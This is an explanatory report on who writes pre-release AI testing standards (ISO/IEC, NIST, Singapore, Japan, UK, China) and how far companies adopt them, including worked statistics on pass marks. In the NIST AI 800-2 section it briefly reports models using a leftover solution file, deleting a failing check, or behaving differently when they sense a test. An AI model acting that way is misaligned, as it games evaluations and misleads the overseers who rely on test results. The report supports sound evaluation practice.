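# Pre-Release Testing Standards for AI Systems: Who Publishes Them and Who Follows Them

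## What counts as a testing standard, and what counts as adopting one

Pre-release testing standards for AI are published instructions for testing an AI system before it reaches users outside the company that built it. A few also specify the result the system has to reach. Standards bodies, governments, industry groups and AI companies write them, on subjects ranging from accuracy to whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon. Most of these standards are not binding. A company may also use a model among its own staff without releasing it, which is called internal deployment, and rules about release do not automatically cover it.

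Electropedia's *testing standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a standard "concerned with test methods", sometimes with extra provisions on matters such as sampling, statistics or the order of the tests. The definition doesn't include a pass mark, so testers who follow such a document exactly have met the standard even if the system performs very badly. This specialist use of "standard" is narrower than the ordinary one, which suggests a required level of performance, so the word can be a little misleading here.

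### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

The most formal of these documents come from bodies such as the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes international standards as documents that recognised bodies approve after building consensus and then review every few years (every five at ISO). A formal standard has no legal force of its own. The Jean Monnet Program's course material on world trade law distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. A product that doesn't meet a standard can still be sold, unlike one that breaks a technical regulation, but customers may prefer a rival product.

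A technical specification resembles a full standard but has a lower status. ISO publishes one when the work is still developing or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard, and may turn it into a standard later. One example is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a 34-page overview of how to test AI systems. ISO also issues technical reports, which only provide information. ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, a 2016 guide for its own committees, warns against using technical reports as stand-alone requirements.

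A government agency can issue guidance without international consensus. It drafts the guidance, usually asks the public for comments, and recommends it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in January 2026 with a draft on how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and NIST hopes for its "voluntary adoption". A newer draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the amount by which access to a model raises what a person can do. The title uses "SI" because a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial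 intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Recent NIST documents likewise call CAISI "CAISSI".

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Anyone can write one. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it produced through a partnership with CAISSI. The aim is to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark produces a score, but somebody else has to decide which score is too high. Once most new models score near the top, developers switch to harder benchmarks, so a law that named a particular one would probably become outdated.

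A code of practice sets out conduct that companies in a field can commit to. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models. A code's influence depends on who backs it and what companies gain or lose by signing.

The last kind of standard is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. The developer writes this policy itself and can change it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, developers name certain capabilities in advance, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and then test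 whether a new model has them.

Ziosi and colleagues compared five of these frameworks with international risk standards. They found that the frameworks included thresholds and evaluation triggers, but often no reason for choosing a threshold. The standards had mature vocabulary and structure but were often abstract. A developer looking for a concrete point at which to stop is therefore more likely to find it in its own policy than in a standard.

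### What a complete release test has to fix

For a test to decide whether a system is released, five things have to be settled: what is tested, how it is tested, which result requires somebody to act (the threshold), who runs the test, and what happens if the system fails it.

Suppose an institute publishes a document called Method C for checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous help with chemistry. Testers ask the chatbot 200 questions, five times each. Two chemists grade every answer from 0 (no use to a novice) to 3 (a working recipe), and the testers report the average with its margin of error. A company runs Method C and its chatbot scores 0.9. Is that score low enough for the company to release it?

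| Element | What somebody has to settle | What Method C provides |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The bare model or the finished chatbot, which version, with which filters and tools | Only the words "a chatbot" |
| Method | Questions, repetitions, grading, statistics | All of it |
| Threshold | The score at which someone must act | Nothing |
| Tester | The developer, a customer or an independent laboratory | Nothing |
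| Consequence | More safeguards, a retest, a delay, no release | Nothing |

Nobody can answer the question from the document. The company could follow Method C faithfully by testing the finished chatbot with every filter on and having its own chemists grade the answers, then decide that 0.9 is low and launch the next morning. A rival could follow the method just as faithfully, get the same score, and hold its product back for six months.

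NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations (an evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves). The document's scope excludes both the interpretation of results and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave.

Standards writers leave some of these gaps on purpose. ISO tells its committees that a test method may set out the process and the thresholds but must not specify who carries out the test. Under this "neutrality principle", a manufacturer, a buyer and an independent body should all be able to apply the same text. The newest edition of the underlying guidance, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), makes it a principle to separate the requirements a thing must meet, the methods for checking it, and the rules for running the assessment.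 This makes sense because a regulator, a hospital and a games company can then share one method while each sets its own limit, and how much risk to accept is hardly a technical question.

The missing threshold is harder to excuse on those grounds. In the same guide, ISO advises that a test method should include acceptance criteria, limits for acceptance and rejection, and the tolerable measurement uncertainty. Thresholds are difficult to set in AI partly because a test score is not a direct measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations as one input, which experts interpret in light of the wider threat. A framework may describe an intolerable capability without specifying which score on which test would show that a model has it.

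Failing a test does not necessarily stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some frameworks list the safeguards a company must add once a model reaches a given capability, while others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place. A company that waits for a result before deciding how to respond will be deciding under commercial pressure. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers write down the possible outcomes beforehand, including stopping development and withholding release.

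### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test than a product

For an ordinary product, the object is the easiest of the five elements to settle. For example, the makers of a camera system that looks for cracks in railway track know its job, the lighting, the speed of the train and the possible consequences of a missed crack. They can count how many cracks it misses per thousand on track like the track it will inspect, and the railway can set an acceptable limit.

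A general-purpose model has no single defined use. The same model may draft contracts in one company and tutor children in another, and other firms will build products on it that its developer did not anticipate. NIST focused its pilot of a testing programme called ARIA on large language models because of "the wide variety of contexts in which they may be used", as NIST official Przybocki put it in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. ARIA's evaluators try to see how systems perform in varied real-world conditions, whereas many existing evaluations only produce a benchmark score.

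Developers cannot test every use of a model, so they tend to test for the worst it could enable. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways of doing so. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that its developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower, it is probably acceptable too. Developers can also look for bottlenecks. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. The most direct approach is a simulation in which novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure the difference in success.

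All of these give a developer information about the model, but a product built on that model may be able to do less or more. A filter can block answers the model would otherwise give, and a search tool or laboratory database can let the product do things the model alone could not. A result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a test report is hard to use if the testers don't state which they examined. Older AI risk management standards are of limited help here because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they predate general-purpose AI.

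### Four degrees of adoption

A company that says it "follows" a standard may mean that it names the document, reports results under it, has an outsider confirm those results, or is bound by law or contract to follow it. All four count here as degrees of adoption, but they differ greatly in how useful they are to someone outside the company.

Suppose the chatbot company writes in its launch notes that its chemistry testing "draws on Method C". That can be true if its staff read the document and borrowed 40 of the 200 questions. To report results, the company would also have to give the score, the version of the chatbot, the number of repetitions, and any departures from the method. An outside laboratory could then rerun the test, or at least review the records. If the company had a legal duty to use Method C, it could no longer drop the method when the result was awkward.

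A company can truthfully cite a testing standard without having shown anything about its system. A standard that gives a test method but no threshold sets no result the company must reach. Voluntary guidance consists largely of recommendations, and a company can follow only some of them. Claiming to follow a standard does not trigger an inspection by ISO, which leaves the running of certification schemes to others. Under the neutrality principle, a manufacturer's own check (a first-party assessment, in ISO's terms) is as legitimate a way to apply a standard as a check by a purchaser (second-party) or an independent body (third-party).

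Ziosi and colleagues found that companies decide how much to disclose under the safety frameworks, and that some frameworks allow them to redact or summarise information to protect security or intellectual property. Even if an outside auditor confirms that testers followed Method C, the chatbot may still be dangerous.

The degrees of adoption also do not fall into a simple order. A law can require a developer to use a standard and then accept the developer's own word that it did, while a company under no obligation may hire a demanding independent laboratory.

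### How a voluntary document gains force

Many testing documents are voluntary at first. A company adopts one because its engineers find it useful, because customers ask about it, or because it wants to prepare early for a law it expects. It can also stop using the document whenever it chooses.

A contract changes that for the parties who sign it. A ministry buying a chatbot can require Method C in the purchase terms, set a maximum score and refuse delivery if the chatbot exceeds it. Other customers gain no rights from the ministry's contract, although the supplier may find it simpler to build one version for everybody. NIST says in its notice on benchmark evaluations that sound evaluation practice can inform procurement decisions.

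European product law uses a less strict method, called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, which supports a particular law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show by other means that it meets the law, which is usually slower and riskier.

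Registration requires a developer to file with an authority before offering the system, and the authority can require the filing to include test results. A licence is stricter because the developer must wait for permission, which officials can refuse or later withdraw. The two are hard to distinguish where officials may decline to accept a filing. ISO/IEC covers these arrangements, and mentions approvals, consents, licences and permissions among the statements that can follow an assessment.

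Standards writers know that lawmakers may borrow their text. The cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) carries the usual notice that reviewers may have to consider a draft's potential for use in national regulations. ISO also advises committees to put requirements in distinct sections so that regulations can incorporate them by reference. It further advises them to give the date of any document they cite. By convention, an undated citation refers to the latest version, including any amendments. If a legislature cited a standard without a date and followed that convention, the committee could change a legal duty by revising the standard.

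Adopting a document by any of these routes does not add an element that the document lacks. If a parliament made Method C compulsory and added nothing to it, every chatbot company in the country would have to ask the 200 questions and report the average, but could then release its chatbot at any score.

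## Test methods published by ISO, NIST and national institutes

None of the voluntary documents described here gives a score at which a developer should withhold a general-purpose model. Several are still drafts and may change or be abandoned.

### The ISO/IEC series on testing AI

ISO and IEC write their main AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, vote on the standards, and companies take part by sending experts to those bodies. The committee's April 2026 plenary in Singapore drew more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to SmartCitiesWorld.

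A standard starts as a proposal that the national bodies vote on. If the proposal passes, the committee registers a work item, and a working group writes a draft and revises it as members comment. A technical specification then needs approval from two-thirds of the committee members who vote. A full international standard also has to pass a ballot of ISO's wider membership.

The committee's main work on testing is the 42119 series. ISO opened the final ballot on Part 2, the overview, in June 2025, closed voting on 4 August and published the document in November. In its introduction, ISO (2025) describes Parts 3, 7 and 8 in the present tense, as if they were already available, but catalogue entries from ISO and the German standards body DIN (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*) show that the work was less advanced.

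| Part of 42119 | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published, November 2025 |
| Part 3 | Verification (does the system meet its specification?) and validation (does it do the job its users need?) | Draft technical specification, April 2026 |
| Part 7 | Red teaming | Approved work item, August 2026 |
| Part 8 | Quality of generative AI systems that answer in text | Approved work item, June 2026 |

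Part 2 is based on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older family of standards for testing any kind of software. Testers list what could go wrong with a system and then choose tests for those problems. Suppose a bank is about to use a model that screens loan applications. If the bank worries that clerks mislabelled some of the old loans in the training data, it checks the labels. If its customers' finances have changed since it collected the data, it tests for concept drift, a drop in performance when new data differ statistically from the training data. Part 2 also describes ways to measure how thoroughly the tests cover the system, but the bank still has to decide how many wrong refusals it will accept.

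It is hard to find out who uses Part 2, because anyone can buy it from ISO for 159 Swiss francs and apply it without telling anybody.

The red-teaming part has been a registered project since April 2025. ISO intends it to cover how testers identify risks and routes of attack and how they plan and run the exercise, whatever technology the system uses.

Singapore proposed Part 8, and the April plenary discussed the proposal. SmartCitiesWorld calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking and red teaming, and its backers want testers in different places to get results that others can reproduce and compare. The ISO proposal treats safety as one aspect of quality. It would also explain how to analyse and interpret results, which is helpful because NAAIMES, for one, left interpretation out of its guidance. ISO says a working group had prepared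 a draft by June 2026.

Part 8 will apply only to systems that take text and return text. A company that sells an agent able to book travel or change a code base will also need other tests. Part 8 builds on the unfinished red-teaming part, so a delay to that part could delay Part 8.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a test result

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard companies most often certify to. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can check all of these, much as auditors check a factory's quality management under ISO 9001.

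The standard treats testing as an activity for the organisation to manage. Its annex includes a control under which the organisation chooses its own tests and criteria for verifying and validating its AI systems, and defines and documents them.

The company whose chatbot scored 0.9 on the imaginary Method C might have a manual that requires staff to run Method C before each launch and a named manager to sign off on the score. The auditor would ask for the test reports and signatures, and could object if somebody had skipped the test or launched above the company's own limit. This check is useful because companies do break their own rules. But if the manual set a very generous limit, the auditor would have little basis for objecting to the chatbot, and would probably never test it on chemistry.

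A certificate also has a stated scope, which may include only some of a company's services. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered a few products, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore has a national programme for adopting the standard and accrediting work under it. The public evidence of adoption is therefore better for ISO/IEC 42001 than for any of the 42119 documents, and outsiders have confirmed that the certified companies manage their AI work in an orderly way.

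### What NIST has finished and what it has only drafted

NIST has published more drafts on testing AI than final documents. The first document in its AI 800 series, AI 800-1, covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft, AI 200-2. In November 2026, NIST added a draft on uplift under a new numbering.

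| NIST document | Subject | Latest listed version |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk of misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of evaluation results | Final report |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring systems after release | Final report |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for a particular use | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
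| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, November 2026 |

The two final reports are the least like testing standards, because AI 800-3 presents research on statistics and AI 800-4 covers what happens after release.

AI 800-1 is the closest of the six to a guide for release decisions. NIST recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, set their own threshold for unacceptable risk, measure the risk, and deploy the model only once they have the risk under control.

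### AI 800-2 from objective to margin of error

AI 800-2 is the most detailed of these documents on how to run a test. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models and independent laboratories. It applies to benchmarks that software runs and grades. These work best when tasks are structured, have answers that software can verify and stay the same over time (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). They are less useful where grading is subjective or where people take part in the task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and adds practical detail for independent testers.

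Testers first write down what the result is for and what ability they want to measure. The ability has to be specific enough for a laboratory to measure, such as how often a chatbot correctly solves written problems from a second-year university chemistry course, rather than whether it is "good at chemistry." The laboratory can then make claims only about solving such problems, not about guiding somebody through an experiment. The purpose also affects which figure matters. A school choosing a homework helper would look at typical answers, whereas someone assessing a danger might look at the worst ones.

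Testers next choose a benchmark, and they should document whether it measures the ability directly or only something related to it. NAAIMES advises them to read some of the questions and check that the difficulty is right, since a benchmark on which every model scores 98% can't distinguish between them. Testers also have to consider contamination, because a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on new ones.

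Keeping the questions private reduces that risk. NIST does this in AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme it launched in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). AITE starts with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

The protocol is the full test procedure, including the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. NIST wants it to allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and control costs. The protocol also covers performance optimisation, which NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. This means adjusting prompts and settings to find out what the model can do.

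Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. NAAIMES recommends keeping the grading identical but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Testers should record how much reasoning they allowed, which company's servers ran the model, and whether its safeguards were on. Smith reports that CAISI considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model with a search engine may look up the answers.

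Testers who keep changing a prompt until the score goes up may end up with one that just happens to suit those questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. With 200 questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46. The testers don't look at the last 46 until they have settled everything else. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

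**Running and debugging.** NAAIMES tells testers to label each version of their code, try a small run first, and keep complete logs of the questions and answers. It also tells them to read the transcripts, because an average can hide strange behaviour. For example, a model may have found a solution file left in the test environment, or deleted a check that its program was failing. It may also act differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, without mentioning it.

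The benchmark can also be at fault. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Models that were confident and right looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability scores for almost every model.

Testers who ask each question several times have to choose how to combine the results into a score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each of five tries. Its average score on that problem will be about 30%. Its chance of passing is 83% if one success is enough (pass@5), but 16% if it must be right at least three times. Pass@5 makes sense for a danger that someone could cause by trying repeatedly, while a hospital would want to know how often the first answer is right. A limit of "50%" in a law would mean very different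 things depending on the scoring method.

**Uncertainty.** NIST recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error with every score. The Princeton researchers note that the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together. The model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. For *n* questions with *r* runs each, a simple version is:

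standard error = √( *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *r*) )

*B* is the variance in the chance of a right answer across questions, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. Say the chatbot always solves 60% of the problems, never solves 20%, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.05. With 200 questions and five runs, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% plus or minus 5.7 points.

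If the laboratory only wants to describe performance on these exact 200 questions, it can leave out *B*/*n*, and the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. With *B*/*n* included, asking every question 50 times would only reduce the margin from 5.7 to about 5.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few questions. If the laboratory sensibly kept just 46 questions for the final result, that margin would grow to about 12 points.

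AI 800-3 uses generalised linear mixed models to get more information from the same data. This statistical method can estimate the difficulty of each question alongside the performance of each model. NIST tested it on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also shows how much of the variation comes from each source, according to the abstract.

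This matters for release because a threshold may fall inside the margin of error. The chatbot's interval runs from about 64% to 76%, so if a rule required extra safeguards at 75%, the test couldn't establish whether the chatbot had reached that level. Someone would have to decide whether to resolve the uncertainty in favor of the company or the public.

Finally, when reporting results, testers publish the details of their tests and limit their claims to what they measured. NIST suggests considering results for individual questions as well as the overall score, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

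The Princeton researchers support most of this but think NIST concentrates too much on accuracy. Two models may each succeed 70% of the time, but one fails on the same tasks in every run while the other fails unpredictably. A company can work around the first model's failures by giving those tasks to people. In more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, the researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

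They also point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, and that these targets depend on how serious a failure would be. They suggest that AI reliability thresholds could similarly inform deployment decisions. AI 800-2 does not set any reliability thresholds.

Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NAAIMES was still citing the initial draft that July. Its guidance is the clearest evidence so far that the document is being used. NIST also says the practices reflect CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with American companies, so CAISI probably follows similar practices itself. Federal buyers may also start to use them, since NIST lists an agreement on evaluation in procurement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government.

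### NIST's work on wider standards and on agents

NIST drafted AI 200-2 to help organisations assess what happens when people use an AI system at work, much of which a benchmark score leaves out. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing what NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". As in an athletics competition, the system goes through a series of events, each producing data on something the organisation cares about. A company and a city council would design different events and set their own goals, so the draft has no common pass mark. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

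NIST has also tried to speed up the writing of formal standards with "zero drafts". It writes a first version with public comments, then hands the text to a standards body led by the private sector, which can develop it into a voluntary standard. In its 2025 outline for a zero draft on testing, NIST put the specific test methods in an appendix because they were so varied and some were immature. It also asked how the document would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance. If the project goes ahead, companies could have two voluntary standards on the same subject.

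NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It is a programme of work, so it has no threshold or users to report. It supports industry-led standards for agents, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know on whose behalf an agent is asking to move money. Smith reports that NIST had already asked companies about threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The US also has a national interest in this work, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the centre's aims.

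### Guides and software from Singapore, Japan and the UK

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a starter kit for testing finished applications built on language models, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. This focus makes the kit more useful than a model benchmark to firms that build such applications. The 2025 consultation draft concentrated on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of private data, and prompts designed to make the application misbehave.

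The kit lets each company decide what result is acceptable. NAAIMES refers to the kit when discussing a case that shows why. One firm that uses AI to screen job applications may mainly want to avoid missing good candidates, while another may mainly want to filter out unqualified ones. Improving the system at one task usually makes it worse at the other, so a single pass mark wouldn't suit both firms.

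Some of Singapore's experience comes from a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants included Standard Chartered and Changi General Hospital. The pilot shows that companies tested real products while Singapore was developing its guidance, but it is weaker evidence that companies follow the kit now. According to SmartCitiesWorld, the proposed Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 builds on the kit, so the kit may eventually have more influence through ISO than under its own name.

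Japan's AI Safety Institute published two guides in September 2024. One lists ten perspectives for evaluating a system, including fairness, privacy, robustness and the control of toxic output, with examples of what to check under each. The other covers red teaming, from planning and attacking the system to reporting the findings and fixing the problems. Both guides are voluntary, and neither sets a threshold. Companies can use them without announcing it, so there is little public evidence of their use.

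The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has had much of its influence through software. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations that puts questions to a model, handles errors and logs the results. NAAIMES recommends Inspect and Singapore's similar tool, Moonshot, because testers who write everything from scratch make more mistakes and their work is harder to check. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, moved its own evaluations to Inspect. Inspect gives testers a common way of recording tests but lets them choose any questions and pass mark.

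UK AISI has also published a protocol for capability elicitation and, with CAISI, a paper on analysing logs. NAAIMES refers readers to the protocol for the three-way division of questions. In another study, UK AISI found that AI systems succeed more often at cybersecurity tasks when testers give them a larger budget for each attempt. A threshold for dangerous hacking ability would therefore need to specify the budget, because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by ending its tests early.

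AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's ten members met in Seoul as they completed their first joint guidance, and that they plan to cover agents next. Several members also published their own advice. Canada's institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but hold back details that would help someone misuse a model or would contaminate future tests. The French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and what results would change the next step. An evaluator who follows this advice will have to ask the developer for a threshold before testing.

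## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

China's national standard for generative AI services has pass marks, unlike the ISO and NIST documents. The main one requires at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Before opening a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company assesses the chatbot's safety and files the assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The company can launch once the CAC accepts the filing.

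### One binding law and two formally voluntary documents

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing from providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can order it to suspend the service. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they do not require a filing for internal deployment.

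The measures require an assessment but do not contain a test. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published one in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, described the document as setting the standard for the Article 17 assessment.

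Its successor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has the same title but is a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it, and it has been in effect since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, and a catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), also lists it as recommended. On paper, then, both documents are voluntary.

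The filing process gives providers a strong reason to use these tests. Under TC260-003, providers are to carry out its assessment when they file and submit the report, and officials can use the document as a reference for judging how safe a service is. The 2025 standard also supports filing and registration. A company could use other methods, but it would have to persuade the officials who decide whether to accept its filing. Under TC260-003, a provider can depart from a requirement if it explains what it did instead and proves that the effect is the same. The Interim Measures do not guarantee acceptance even to a company that meets every numerical requirement.

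### From self-assessment to launch

The most detailed account of the process is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers described procedures that kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another, so some details are probably out of date.

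A company usually starts with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. This requirement dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to register. For generative AI, the CAC added a second, much more demanding filing, which generally applies to every chatbot or image generator open to the public. The company sends in its self-assessment report, user agreement, data-labelling rules, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial internet office can question the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

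Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a licence. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. It also cites Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The test accounts and repeated rounds fit Sheehan's description better, and either way a company can't launch while it waits.

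Officials in Beijing now put the average filing time at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026), Carvao compares the Chinese process with pre-release testing in the United States, but notes that China's is deeply tied to control of information.

### The questions and the pass marks

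The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, and cover answers that are badly wrong or no help to the user.

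The company writes questions to cover all 31 risks, draws a random sample, and checks the answers. An answer passes if it contains none of the risks. People grade one sample, and software using keywords and classification models grades another.

| Test in GB/T 45654-2025 | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, graded by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% pass |
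| Safety of answers, graded by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first of the two refusal tests and fail the second. The second test's questions, which the chatbot must not refuse, have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't meet the standard by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. With samples of 300, the model has to refuse at least 285 questions from the first test's bank and no more than 15 from the second's.

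Training data must also meet pass marks. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of those must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the total, and 98% of those items must pass. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

These numbers hardly changed between the two documents, although TC260-003 had separate samples for keywords and classification models. Their status did change, because the 2025 standard puts only the 90% pass rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources in its main text. The bank sizes, samples and refusal limits are in an appendix "for Reference", whereas TC260-003 put the refusal limits among its requirements.

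The standard also specifies what the company tests, at least for the 90% rule. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, without further processing, so a company can't rely on a filter to remove bad answers before anyone grades them. The tester still chooses the model's settings and how many times to ask each question.

### How often a borderline service would pass

Suppose a company tests a chatbot that would give a safe answer to 88% of all the questions it might put in its bank. It is two points below the limit and ought to fail. But the company only tests 1,000 questions, and it may happen to draw some easy ones. If *p* is the true pass rate and each question is an independent draw, the chance of getting at least 900 safe answers is:

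P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*), for *k* from 900 to 1,000

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* safe answers. At 88%, the company should expect 880 safe answers, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. It needs 20 more than that, which is nearly two standard deviations above the expected number.

| True pass rate | Chance of passing one sample of 1,000 |
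|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test is good at distinguishing a service that gives safe answers 88% of the time from one that does so 92% of the time, but near the 90% limit the result is mostly chance. A service at exactly 90%, which meets the standard, fails almost half the time, while a service at 89% passes about one time in six. Any fixed threshold has this problem, and a larger sample only narrows the range of services affected. A regulator that wanted more certainty could require a margin, such as 916 safe answers instead of 900. That would cut the chance of passing at exactly 90% to about 5%, but it would also fail many services that are above the limit.

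The standard's second sample makes passing harder. If the two samples were independent and the software graded exactly as people do, a service at 90% would pass both only 28% of the time. But the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts, and with three tries, that service would have about a 62% chance of passing both samples at least once.

The chance of passing also depends on the size of the question bank. If a company writes only the minimum 2,000 questions and its chatbot always answers a given question the same way, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank. The 88% service would then pass one sample 0.4% of the time. Such a sample measures performance on the bank more reliably, but it gives no extra assurance about questions outside the bank.

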